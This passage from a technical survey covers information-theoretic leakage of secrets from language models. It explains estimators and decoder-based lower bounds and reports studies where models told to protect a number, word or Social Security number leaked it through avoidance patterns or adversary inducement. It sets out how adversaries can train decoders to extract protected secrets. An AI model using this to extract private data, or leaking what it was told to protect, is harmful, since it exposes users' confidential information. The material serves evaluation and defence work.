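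Their model also makes the best adaptive strategy much easier to find. The method, backward induction, works from the last turn to the first. For each state of the adversary's knowledge, it chooses the query with the highest sum of immediate and expected later leakage. With ten queries, two replies and five turns, there are about 64 million states to consider, whereas the exhaustive search by Köpf and Basin takes on the order of 10³² steps. Unlike a greedy search, backward induction also accounts for queries whose benefit comes a turn later.

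### Chat history and fresh sessions

All these results assume that answers are stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the secret, the current query, and its own independent randomness. This is false within a single chat, because the model takes the whole conversation as input before it responds.

The test for groups fails first. For the model that reports a coin toss R and then S XOR R, a tester who checked only single responses would put both values of the secret bit S in one group and wrongly conclude that nothing can leak.

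Adaptive strategies can also leak more than fixed ones when a model's answers depend on the conversation history. Suppose a model plays the envelope game with 1,000 envelopes and answers only the first two questions about each secret. An adaptive adversary always learns the bit. An adversary with a fixed list of questions learns it only if it is in one of the first two envelopes on the list, so this strategy leaks 0.002 of the 1 bit, and a longer list doesn't help.

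Fresh sessions come closer to satisfying the assumption. If every new session starts from the same hidden context, and the service samples each response anew, then the transcripts of separate sessions are independent once the secret is fixed. One can then treat a whole session as a single query, where the query is the adversary's rule for conducting the session and the answer is everything the adversary sees in it. If the lengths of sessions and messages are limited, there are finitely many rules and transcripts, as the theorem requires. Two secrets then belong to the same group only if every rule gives the same distribution of transcripts for both.

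The assumption still fails if the assistant remembers earlier sessions, if the service stores and reuses responses or blocks an account after suspicious questions, or if the secret changes between sessions. Boreale and Pampaloni point to work by Mardziel and colleagues on systems with memory and changing secrets. That work also uses backward induction, but it measures leakage by gain functions.

Changing one digit in a model's context will usually change the probabilities of its responses at least slightly. If so, every secret is in a group of its own, and by the theorem the leakage approaches H(S) as the number of fresh sessions grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give the number of sessions needed, which depends on how different the responses are.

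### One bit behind 40% noise

Suppose the secret is one fair bit and the model reports it wrongly 40% of the time. Each answer leaks 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits, so learning the whole bit takes at least 35 questions (1/0.029, rounded up).

The adversary needs far more answers than the minimum. If errors are independent, the adversary's best guess is the more frequent answer. That guess is still wrong 11% of the time after 35 answers, and it takes about 130 answers to reduce the error rate to 1%.

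| Number of answers | Chance that the majority is wrong | Actual total leakage (bits) | Sum of single-answer leakages (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 11 | 25% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 35 | 11% | 0.61 | 1.02 |
| 131 | 1.0% | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| 301 | 0.02% | 0.999 | 8.7 |

The last column shows how much the adversary would learn if every answer revealed as much as the first, as Kaneko and Baldwin's mistaken equation assumes. At 131 answers the total is 3.8 bits, but the secret contains only 1 bit.

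The error falls exponentially, for a reason that takes only a little arithmetic. The majority misleads the adversary only if at least half of the *n* answers are wrong. Any particular sequence with that many errors has a probability of at most (0.4 × 0.6)^(n/2), and there are fewer than 2ⁿ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the chance of error:

chance of error < 2ⁿ × 0.24^(n/2) = 0.96^(n/2) ≈ 0.98ⁿ.

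So in the long run each answer cuts the error by about 2%, and about 34 further answers halve it.

The same pattern holds for larger secrets and other kinds of noise. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) considers an adversary who sees many independent responses drawn from the same distribution, which depends on the secret. If each possible secret gives a different distribution, the mutual information approaches H(S), and the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of responses. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) proved this exponential convergence for mutual information and several related measures. The 2024 paper extends it to a broad class of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and g-leakage.

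The speed depends on the Chernoff information, which measures how fast repeated samples separate two distributions. For secrets s and s′ and responses a it is

C(s, s′) = −log₂ min Σ P(a|s)^λ × P(a|s′)^(1−λ),

where the sum runs over all responses and the minimum over λ between 0 and 1. For the noisy bit, the minimum is at λ = 1/2 and equals 0.98, the factor found above, so C is 0.029 bits. With more than two secrets, the lowest value of C over all pairs sets the pace. A model could give away most four-digit codes quickly and still keep the adversary waiting a long time to separate two codes that affect its responses in almost the same way.

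The adversary needs far more answers when the secret barely affects them, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference that the secret makes. If the model reports the bit correctly 50.05% of the time, instead of 60%, the adversary needs about 5.4 million answers for a 1% chance of error. Two of the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested may be in this position, since their responses barely depended on the secret and the decoders did no better than chance on numbers of four digits or more. Recovering the whole secret from such a model could be possible in theory but hopeless with any realistic number of questions.

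### Noise that never changes

The exponential fall requires fresh randomness in every answer. Kaneko and Baldwin assume this in their theorem, where each reply depends on the query, the target and a random number unrelated to anything earlier. If the service stores its first answer to a question and resends it when the question is repeated, the second copy adds no information. A model with random sampling switched off also repeats its answer when given an identical input.

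Suppose the model makes its 40% error only once, at the start, and then repeats the same answer. The first answer leaks 0.029 bits, and 131 answers together leak no more, because the other 130 are copies. The model that errs independently each time also leaks 0.029 bits in its first answer, but its 131 answers together reveal 96% of the bit, compared with 3% here. Asking each question only once can't distinguish the two models.

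Taylor and colleagues use a survey to show how a second answer to the same question can leak more of a secret. Half the participants have a criminal record, and the published answer to the question about it is wrong with probability 1/6. An adversary who sees a "no" and concludes that the participant has no record is right with probability 5/6. If a second, independently altered answer for the same person is "yes", that probability falls back to 1/2. On average, though, the second answer raises the leakage from 0.35 bits to 0.55. If the publisher had altered each answer once and always released the same version, the leakage would have stayed at 0.35 bits.

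Even if a language model always gives identical answers to identical questions, rewording a question may be enough to get a fresh error. The protection is reliable only if the error about a given fact stays the same however the question is worded, and if the adversary can't predict the error. If a model always reports the opposite of the secret bit, anyone who has practised on the same model can reverse its answer and learn the bit at once.

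### What stops the leakage short

The obstacles to full recovery can all be illustrated with a random four-digit code, which holds 13.29 bits.

| Obstacle | Example | Most that can leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The responses don't depend on the secret | Every question gets the same refusal | 0 |
| Some secrets are indistinguishable | The model answers truthfully about the first two digits only | 6.64 |
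| The conversation is too short | The service allows ten truthful yes-or-no answers | 10.00 |
| The noise persists | The model reads the code from a note that is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise contains a random wrong code | 11.49 |

Asking more questions helps the adversary only against the limit on turns, because the other three limits hold for a conversation of any length. In the last example, an adversary can learn exactly what the note says and still have 1.80 bits of uncertainty about the true code.

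The number of questions needed to recover nearly the whole secret depends heavily on the kind of answer. Questions that halve the remaining codes and checks of whole guesses can both eventually distinguish every code from the others, so both can leak all 13.29 bits. Halving takes 14 questions, while guess-and-check takes 9,860 just to bring the average remaining uncertainty down to 0.1 bits.

Antonopoulos and Terauchi give simple tests for this difference in deterministic systems with equally likely secrets. A system has an attack slope if the adversary can always find a short series of queries that cuts the number of remaining candidates by a fixed factor, whatever the replies. A system that reveals one requested bit of the secret per query has an attack slope, since each answer halves the candidates. A system has a defence slope of *h* if every query has some possible reply that eliminates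 fewer than *h* candidates. In such a system, the chance of finding the secret after *n* queries is less than (*n* + 2) × *h* divided by the number of secrets. Guess-and-check has a defence slope of 2, because a "no" eliminates at most one candidate. For 14 checks of a four-digit code, the bound is 0.32% and the true chance is 0.15%.

The defence slope can miss a safe system. The program that reports only whether the number of 1s is even or odd eliminates half the candidates with its first answer, so its defence slope is not small. Yet its later answers eliminate no more candidates. Counting the groups shows immediately that this program is safe.

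*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* finds a similar division among deterministic systems with finitely many internal states, in which one user keeps acting in secret while another user watches and acts too. The maximum leakage over time grows either like the logarithm of the number of steps or in direct proportion to it, with nothing in between. The author calls the first kind of system safe and the second dangerous, and gives an efficient algorithm for telling them apart. If the number of possible transcripts grows in proportion to time, as it does for guess-and-check, leaking 128 bits takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, compared with 128 steps at one bit per step. The theorem doesn't cover systems that make random choices, such as a chatbot that samples its text. The paper leaves that case as an open problem.

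### Recoverable in principle, recoverable in practice

The analysis so far assumes an adversary who can calculate the posterior exactly, however much computation that takes. Cryptography relies on real adversaries being unable to do this.

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. It is quick to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. Suppose a model never states its secret but reveals the secret's 256-bit hash. If the secret is a random nine-digit code, it holds 29.90 bits. The billion possible codes almost certainly all have different hashes, so the remaining uncertainty is practically zero. An adversary can hash every code and look for the match, which takes 17 minutes at a million hashes a second.

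Now let the secret be a random 256-bit key. If the hash function behaves like a random function, some keys share a hash, and about 0.83 bits of the 256 remain uncertain. An adversary with unlimited computing power would guess the right key 63% of the time. But the same search could have to go through all 2²⁵⁶ keys, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years even at a billion billion hashes a second.

In both cases the mutual information is almost equal to the entropy of the secret, so it can't be used to distinguish the secret that can be recovered from the one that is safe for now. The search works for the nine-digit code because the code has few possible values, so hashing a short secret offers little protection.

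Finding a revealing question can be as hard as interpreting the answer. Boreale and Pampaloni consider a system that holds one secret bit and a logical formula. It returns the secret bit if the adversary's query makes the formula true and returns 0 otherwise. A single query can therefore reveal the whole secret, but finding that query means solving the satisfiability problem for the formula. Deciding whether any single query leaks anything is NP-hard for systems described in this compact way, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Testers face the same difficulty as adversaries, since they can try many queries, find no leak, and still miss the one that reveals the secret.

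Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account. The analyst first chooses a set V of prediction methods that the observer can use, for example all programs that finish within an hour on a certain computer. Each method *f* reads the transcript x and gives a probability f[x](s) to every possible secret. The remaining uncertainty for this observer is the average surprise under the best available method:

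H_V(S|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](s)).

Without the transcript, the observer chooses the best method that makes its prediction blind, which gives H_V(S). The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|X).

When V contains every possible prediction method, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For any other V, the analyst must make sure the observer can ignore the transcript. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero when the transcript and the secret are independent. A single transcript can still mislead the observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which is negative when a prediction method would have done better without the input.

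An adversary who can compute a million hashes a second for an hour gets 29.90 bits of usable information from the hash of the nine-digit code and practically none from the hash of the 256-bit key. An observer who reads the transcript but can't compute hashes gets no usable information from either.

Usable information lacks two properties of mutual information. First, processing a transcript can never increase its mutual information with the secret, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes the content readable even though a reader with unlimited computation could already have found it in the encrypted text. Second, usable information isn't symmetric, since a key lets someone predict its hash perfectly, but the hash doesn't let them predict the key.

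Low mutual information protects the secret against every adversary, including one with better computers or a better method, but the measure can make a harmless disclosure look like a total loss, as it does for the hashed key. Low usable information protects the secret only against the methods in V. An adversary can keep the transcript and try again when better methods exist, so a defender who relies on usable information has to be right about what adversaries will be able to compute for as long as the secret matters.

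## Estimating leakage from a language model's transcripts

The calculations so far require knowing P(x | s), the probability of each response under each secret. Nobody can write down these probabilities for a chatbot's free text, so an evaluator has to run the model, collect transcripts and estimate the leakage from them.

### Planting secrets and training a decoder

Choosing the secrets gives the evaluator a big advantage over an adversary. The evaluator draws many secrets from a known prior, such as uniformly random four-digit codes, and puts each into a fresh copy of the model's context. The evaluator then runs the same strategy against every copy and records the transcripts. Finally, the evaluator trains a decoder on most of the secret-transcript pairs and tests it on the rest, because a decoder can memorize its training pairs and score perfectly on them even if nothing leaks.

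An adversary can prepare in the same way by practising on the same public model with made-up secrets. From the practice transcripts, the adversary learns how the model's responses depend on a secret, but nothing about the victim's secret. Fairoze and colleagues put the one-time cost of their most expensive preparation for four-digit numbers at about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, at August 2026 prices.

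### Why the decoder gives a lower bound

Let q(s|x) be the probability the decoder gives to secret s after reading transcript x. The decoder's cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1/q(s|x)), where s is the true secret. A decoder that always gives the true secret a probability of 1 scores 0 bits, and one that ignores the transcript and gives every four-digit code the same probability scores 13.29 bits.

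To compare this with the true posterior P(s|x), split the logarithm in two:

cross-entropy = average of log₂(1/P(s|x)) + average of log₂(P(s|x)/q(s|x)).

The first average is H(S|X). The second is the penalty for using the wrong probabilities, and it can't be negative. To see this, turn the fraction over and use the fact that log₂ y is at most (y − 1)/ln 2. For any transcript, the average of log₂(q/P) is then at most (Σq − ΣP)/ln 2. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so this is zero. Hence

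H(S|X) ≤ cross-entropy, and I(S;X) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace this bound to Barber and Agakov and note that it is often unusable because H(S) is unknown. But an evaluator who planted the secrets knows H(S) exactly.

The penalty applies to both underconfident and overconfident decoders. The model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in a hundred leaks 0.92 bits. A decoder that assigns each answer a 90% probability of being correct has a cross-entropy of 0.18 bits, which gives an estimated leak of only 0.82 bits. One that assigns 99.99% gives an estimate of 0.87 bits, because its rare mistakes add heavily to the cross-entropy. A completely certain decoder would have an infinite cross-entropy after its first mistake.

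The lower bound can be negative. In one test by Fairoze and colleagues, decoders for GPT-5.4 nano scored between 10.65 and 11.52 bits on two-digit numbers, which hold only 6.64 bits. The resulting bounds, all below −4 bits, are valid but uninformative because mutual information is never negative, so the evaluator can replace them with zero.

Xu and colleagues write H_V(S|X) for the lowest cross-entropy within a family of decoders. The test therefore measures the usable information for that family, provided the family can also reproduce the prior. A better decoder can raise the figure even if the transcripts stay the same.

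### How many test secrets

The cross-entropy on held-out secrets is a sample average, so it has a margin of error. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives a bound on this error for decoders whose loss on a single case can't exceed F. With N independent test cases, the measured average is within F × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ.

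An evaluator can cap the loss on each case by mixing 10% of a uniform guess into the decoder's probabilities, which raises the average loss by at most 0.15 bits. For a four-digit code, the loss on one case is then at most 16.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 bits with 100 test secrets and 0.23 bits with 10,000. These margins cover the worst case, and a smaller one may be justified if the actual losses vary little. Several responses about the same secret aren't independent cases, so N has to be the number of secrets.

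### Counting instead of decoding

The older method is to count how often each secret occurs with each response and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This needs no decoder, but in small samples it overstates the leak because it counts chance associations between secrets and responses as leakage.

Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow*, derive the size of the error. With K possible secrets, M possible responses and n transcripts, the estimate is too high by about

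(K − 1)(M − 1)/(2n) nats

when n is large and every combination can occur. If the secret is one digit, the responses fall into 20 types and the evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, counting will report about 0.12 bits of leakage from a model that leaks nothing. Evaluators can subtract an estimate of this error and calculate a confidence interval.

Even with the correction, counting doesn't work when the responses are free text. If all 1,000 transcripts are different, each one occurs with only one secret, so it appears to identify that secret with certainty. For two-digit numbers, the estimate would be about 6.6 bits, nearly the whole secret, even if the model's text didn't depend on the number at all.

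*Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024) calculates that 30,000 samples, or three times the number of possible secrets multiplied by the number of possible replies, whichever is larger, are enough to bring the error of a count-based estimate below one bit with 95% confidence. For a four-digit code, 60,000 samples are enough if the model answers only yes or no, and 3 million are enough if it has 100 possible replies.

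A learned decoder does better than counting because it can treat similar transcripts alike. *F-BLEAU* (2019) made this argument for security testing in general. Its method compares each output with its nearest neighbours to estimate the chance that the best guess of the secret is wrong. It needs far fewer samples than counting when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret.

### Estimators that score pairs

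Three popular neural estimators, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, train a network called a critic to give a score f(s,x) to a secret s and a transcript x, rather than to predict the secret. Matched pairs come from the same conversation, and the evaluator makes mismatched pairs by shuffling the secrets. The better the critic separates the two kinds of pair, the higher the estimate. None of the estimators requires H(S), so they also work when the secret's prior is unknown.

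MINE calculates, in nats,

average of f over matched pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs).

This is a lower bound on the mutual information for any critic when the averages are exact, but as Poole and colleagues point out, it is neither a lower nor an upper bound when they are estimated from a finite sample. A few rare mismatched pairs with very high scores can dominate the true average of e^f. If the sample misses them, the evaluator subtracts too little and the estimate is too high.

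NWJ replaces the logarithm with a simpler term:

average of f over matched pairs − (average of e^f over mismatched pairs)/e.

On average, this estimate is no higher than the true mutual information, but it can be extremely noisy. Xu and colleagues show that with the best possible critic and N samples, the estimate's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true mutual information in nats. If the transcripts reveal a whole four-digit code, e^I is 10,000. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits.

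InfoNCE has less noise but a hard ceiling. It works with batches of K pairs and averages the logarithm of this fraction:

e^f for the matched pair / average of e^f over the K candidate pairs.

The matched pair is one of the K candidates, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. This limit is 5 bits with a batch of 32 and 6 bits with a batch of 64. The evaluator would need a batch of at least 10,000 to show that a four-digit code had leaked completely.

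Researchers have tried to combine the strengths of these methods. Poole and colleagues blended NWJ with InfoNCE, which raises the ceiling but adds noise. They concluded that none of the methods they studied was both accurate and stable when the mutual information was large and the batch small. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE so that, for very large batches, it moves between the bound behind MINE and the looser NWJ bound. Kaneko and Baldwin reported the highest of the MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE estimates for each data point, which isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound because MINE's estimate isn't.

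McAllester and Stratos compared the methods on artificial data with known mutual information, using batches of 128. Their own method estimates two entropies with ordinary prediction models and subtracts one from the other. The table gives the results in nats.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
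| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE stopped at ln 128 = 4.85, the highest value it could give. The researchers tuned every method using the right answer, so the comparison makes them all look better than they would in practice. The difference-of-entropies method also had the advantage of a model with the correct mathematical form, although a version with the wrong form did about as well.

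### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit on every possible estimator. Consider any method that takes N samples and reports a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct 99% of the time whatever the underlying distribution. With at least 50 samples, such a method will report more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

at most 4% of the time. For 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. Certifying a leak of 128 bits would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples.

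The reason resembles the birthday problem, in which a group of people much smaller than the square root of the number of possible birthdays will probably have no birthday in common. An evaluator who draws N values and sees no repeats can't tell whether the source has 2¹²⁸ equally likely values or only several times N². The smaller source has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a method that has to be right in both cases can't report more than that.

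This limit does not apply to an evaluator who planted the secrets, because the known prior rules out the smaller source. The evaluator only needs an upper limit on H(S|X), and the decoder's cross-entropy is one. Suppose a model prints its random 128-bit key in every conversation, and a decoder gives the printed key a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all keys. The cross-entropy is 0.01 bits. With 1,000 test conversations and the margin of error given earlier, the evaluator can certify a leak of at least 122 bits with 95% confidence, while a method that doesn't know the prior can certify at most 27 bits.

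An evaluator with access to the model's weights sometimes does not need a decoder. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the evaluator can put each possible secret into the context, calculate the probability of the recorded responses, and apply Bayes' rule. For a four-digit code, this takes 10,000 calculations per transcript and gives the exact posterior. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* tracks an exact posterior over 128 candidate datasets in a similar way. A 128-bit key has too many candidates to test them all, but Poole and colleagues give formulas that use a random batch of candidates to calculate a lower and an upper bound, though the upper bound is unreliable when the batch is too small.

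### Eight models told to protect a number

Fairoze and colleagues applied the decoder method to commercial models in a paper from August 2026, revised that November. They placed a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the context, with an instruction to keep it private, and then sent ordinary, unrelated requests. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses to each prompt for each secret. Most of the decoders were small language models that they trained to predict the digits from the responses. They tested the decoders on a held-out tenth of the secrets.

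The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4, and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their developers' documentation dates from August 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers collected the main data in April 2026. The companies have since released newer models, and xAI retired both Grok models in May.

The table shows the best results for two-digit numbers on seven of the models. The last two columns give lower bounds on the leakage, one calculated from the cross-entropy and the other from the success rate using Fano's inequality. Both bounds treat the measured figures as exact.

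| Model | Recovered | Lowest cross-entropy (bits) | Leakage by cross-entropy, at least (bits) | Leakage by success rate, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% of numbers | 0.54 | 6.10 | 6.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% of numbers | 2.06 | 4.58 | 6.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% of digits | 2.94 | 3.70 | 6.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% of digits | 3.09 | 3.55 | 6.52 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% of digits | 5.21 | 1.43 | 5.68 |
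| Grok 4.1 Fast | not given | 6.52 | 0.12 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | not given | 6.62 | 0.02 | – |

Longer numbers were harder to recover. At four digits, the decoders did best on Claude Opus 4.6, recovering 82% of numbers, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44%. The 82% came from an adaptive strategy whose decoders had 50,000 secrets instead of 1,000. At eight digits, the decoders did best on Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovering 41% of digits, compared with 10% by guessing. The first digit leaked most, and the decoders recovered it every time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoders did no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits. All eight models had refused every direct request for the secret.

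For one- and two-digit numbers, every value in the test set also appeared in training. This is fair, because an adversary can also practise on all 100 two-digit numbers. At four digits, only five of the 98 distinct test values in the 1,000-secret experiment had appeared in training, so decoders had to learn a pattern that worked for new numbers.

As a check, the researchers trained identical decoders on shuffled secrets. These decoders did almost no better than chance, so the results aren't a by-product of the training method.

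### Full recovery with two bits left

The row for Claude Opus 4.6 combines full recovery with 2.06 bits of apparent uncertainty. Even if the two figures come from different configurations of prompts and decoders, the configuration that recovered every number must have scored at least 2.06 bits, because that was the lowest cross-entropy of any configuration. This assumes that the researchers scored it on both measures. That configuration ranked the right number first every time but gave it a typical probability of 24% or less, so it was underconfident. Grok 4 is a starker case, with 94.5% of digits correct and a cross-entropy of at least 5.21 bits.

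Averaging predictions is a common cause of underconfidence. If ten independent responses each point to the digit 7 with a probability of 49%, together they justify near certainty, but the average of the ten probabilities is still 49%. Fairoze and colleagues combine the predictions of several decoders, so averaging may have caused the underconfidence here.

An evaluator can often correct the problem without collecting more data. In the earlier example, the decoder always gives the right digit a probability of 49%, so its cross-entropy on two digits is 2.06 bits. If the evaluator cubes all ten probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the right digit gets 98.6% and the cross-entropy falls to 0.04 bits. The ranking of the digits, and so the success rate, stays the same. The evaluator has to choose the power on separate validation data, because choosing it on the test secrets would bias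 the result.

So the 2.06-bit figure mostly reflects the decoder, and the success rate gives a better estimate of the leak. The success rate is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 100 secrets. Even with a perfect score on 100 secrets, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, which would lower the minimum leakage from 6.64 bits to 6.25. Picking the best of many configurations on the same test secrets also biases the result somewhat upward.

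### Avoidance as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues think the leak occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would occur by chance. They call this suppression and measure it as 1 minus the ratio of how often the model writes the number to how often it would by chance. A score of 1 means the model never writes the number.

A model can leak information about a secret by avoiding it in otherwise random output. If it picks two-digit numbers uniformly at random but never picks the secret one, about 14 candidates remain unused after 200 picks, so the picks have leaked nearly 3 of the secret's 6.64 bits.

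The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test that put other numbers of the same length in the context. Decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models tested, but recovered the other numbers only at chance rates from all six. Suppression also rises with leakage across the eight models, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but this mainly reflects the difference between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among three leaky models the correlation falls to 0.50, which is not evidence of a relationship with so few models, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaks more than GPT-5.4 while suppressing slightly less.

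Stronger instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover from some models. The decoder got 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right with a one-line instruction and 64% with a long formal policy. GPT-5.4 showed a similar rise, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. These figures come from ten test secrets per model. The decoders had also trained on only one of the wordings, so a low score under another might partly be due to the difference in wording. However, the suppression measure, which doesn't use a decoder, also fell under the casual wordings.

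The paper's broader claim that more capable models leak more has weaker support. In the open model OLMo 3 32B Think, the cross-entropy for two-digit numbers fell from 2.91 bits before post-training to 1.37 bits after. For the eight commercial models, the researchers compared a public capability ranking only with how varied the models' digits were, and the correlation is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is removed.

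### Memories, and the conditions for the attack

The same paper tested whether ordinary writing reveals what a model remembers about its user. The secret was whether a particular memory, such as a health condition or a financial event, was in the context of Claude Opus 4.6. A trained decoder detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. A judge model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At that false-alarm rate, the decoder detected 14.0%.

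If half of the memories are present, each of the decoder's yes-or-no verdicts gives about 0.07 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether a memory is present. That is a real but weak signal, and it does not reveal the memory's contents. The test covered 15 memories from a single user profile.

The results on numbers depend on two stated conditions. The adversary has to know the length of the secret, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits, and the context has to single out the protected value, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The adversary also has to know which model is answering, although decoders trained on one leaky model worked to some extent on others. The numbers were uniformly random, and real secrets often have a structure that could make recovery easier or harder.

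### Secret words in stories

In May 2026, Holtzman and West asked whether a secret also affects writing that contains no numbers. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and had it write a short story. None of the stories contained the word. In one test, a second copy of the model saw two stories and chose which was written with a given secret word in the prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other, it read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

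All seven models also wrote stories under a stronger instruction to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. The table shows the results.

| Model | Right story chosen, told not to reveal | Right story chosen, told to hide harder | Word named, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
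| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Telling the seven models to try harder to hide the word reduced readers' correct guesses from 45 to 2 in 210 trials. When readers chose between two stories, however, their success rate fell far below 50% for most models, and a reader who is reliably wrong can reverse the answer. For GPT-5.4, the stronger instruction lowered the success rate from 41.9% to 8.8%, which raised the estimated leak about which story is which from about 0.02 bits to 0.57 bits.

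The cause looks like suppression. Under the stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the story whose secret word was "lighthouse".

Leakage also rose with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion version reached 59% and the two larger ones 83% to 84%. But by default each model read its own stories, so the small models' stories may have leaked secrets that those models failed to detect. The choice of reader matters, since Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories correctly and DeepSeek itself only 78%.

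The study's results are less certain than its significance tests suggest. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and testing each pair in both orders and with both words gives the 420 trials reported for each model. The trials therefore reuse the same few stories and aren't independent. The effect did reappear with other sets of words, but was weaker for randomly chosen nouns.

### What a low score leaves open

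Any figure from such a test sits at the bottom of a chain:

H(S) − cross-entropy ≤ leakage of the tested strategy ≤ leakage of the best strategy.

A high score proves that the model leaks. A low score may reflect a poor decoder as well as poor questions.

Different decoders can recover very different amounts of a secret from the same transcripts. Fairoze and colleagues also sent the models 178 requests from real users, with a one-digit secret in the context, and removed every digit from the responses before decoding. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used a numerical summary of each response's meaning was right 10% of the time, no better than chance, while one that used the response's length was right 41% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder based on meaning was right more often than the one based on length (61% against 51%).

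An untrained reader can miss a leak in the same way. Holtzman and West report no leakage through short jokes, because readers matched joke to word only about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 told one stock joke for 11 of the 15 secret words and another for the remaining four. If it always told the same joke for the same word, the joke would leak 0.84 bits to anyone who had learned the pairing, even though neither joke is related to the words. One joke per word is too few to tell whether the pairing is stable.

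The choice of questions matters just as much. In the tests with two-digit numbers, requests for numerical output leaked most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing that the decoders could detect. A tester who had used only open-ended requests would have passed all eight models. The best strategy also varies by model. Compared with fixed requests, adapting the requests to the digits recovered so far raised the four-digit success rate from 44% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

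Fairoze and colleagues also tested an adversary who induced the model to pass on a secret, a nine-digit US Social Security number held by a personal assistant. The adversary obtained the complete number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude wrote the number out openly in 69 of its trials, so a simple text search would have caught most of those leaks. Gemini never wrote it out openly. Neither model had disclosed any part of the number when asked directly.

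## Limits on total leakage that can be guaranteed in advance

Testing can show that a model leaks, but only a proof can put an upper limit on how much. The easiest limits come from allowing few or short replies, or from giving the model no access to the secret. Otherwise the provider has to add randomness between the secret and the answers, so that different secrets produce nearly the same distribution of answers, but this also makes the answers less useful.

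### Differential privacy in bits

Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much randomness to add. It applies to a collection of records, such as patients' files or training texts, and to any program that releases something computed from them. Let S be one record, K all the other records and X the release. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every release x, all values k of the other records and any two values s and s′ of the one record,

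P(x | s, k) ≤ e^ε × P(x | s′, k).

Changing one record can therefore multiply the probability of a release by at most e^ε.

A limit on leakage follows quickly. For someone who knows k but not the record, the probability of x is the average of P(x | s′, k) over the possible values s′. Each of these is at least e^(−ε) × P(x | s, k), so their average is too. Hence

ln [P(x | s, k) / P(x | k)] ≤ ε.

The mutual information I(S;X|K) is the average of the left-hand side, so the release leaks at most ε nats about the record. This bound holds for any prior.

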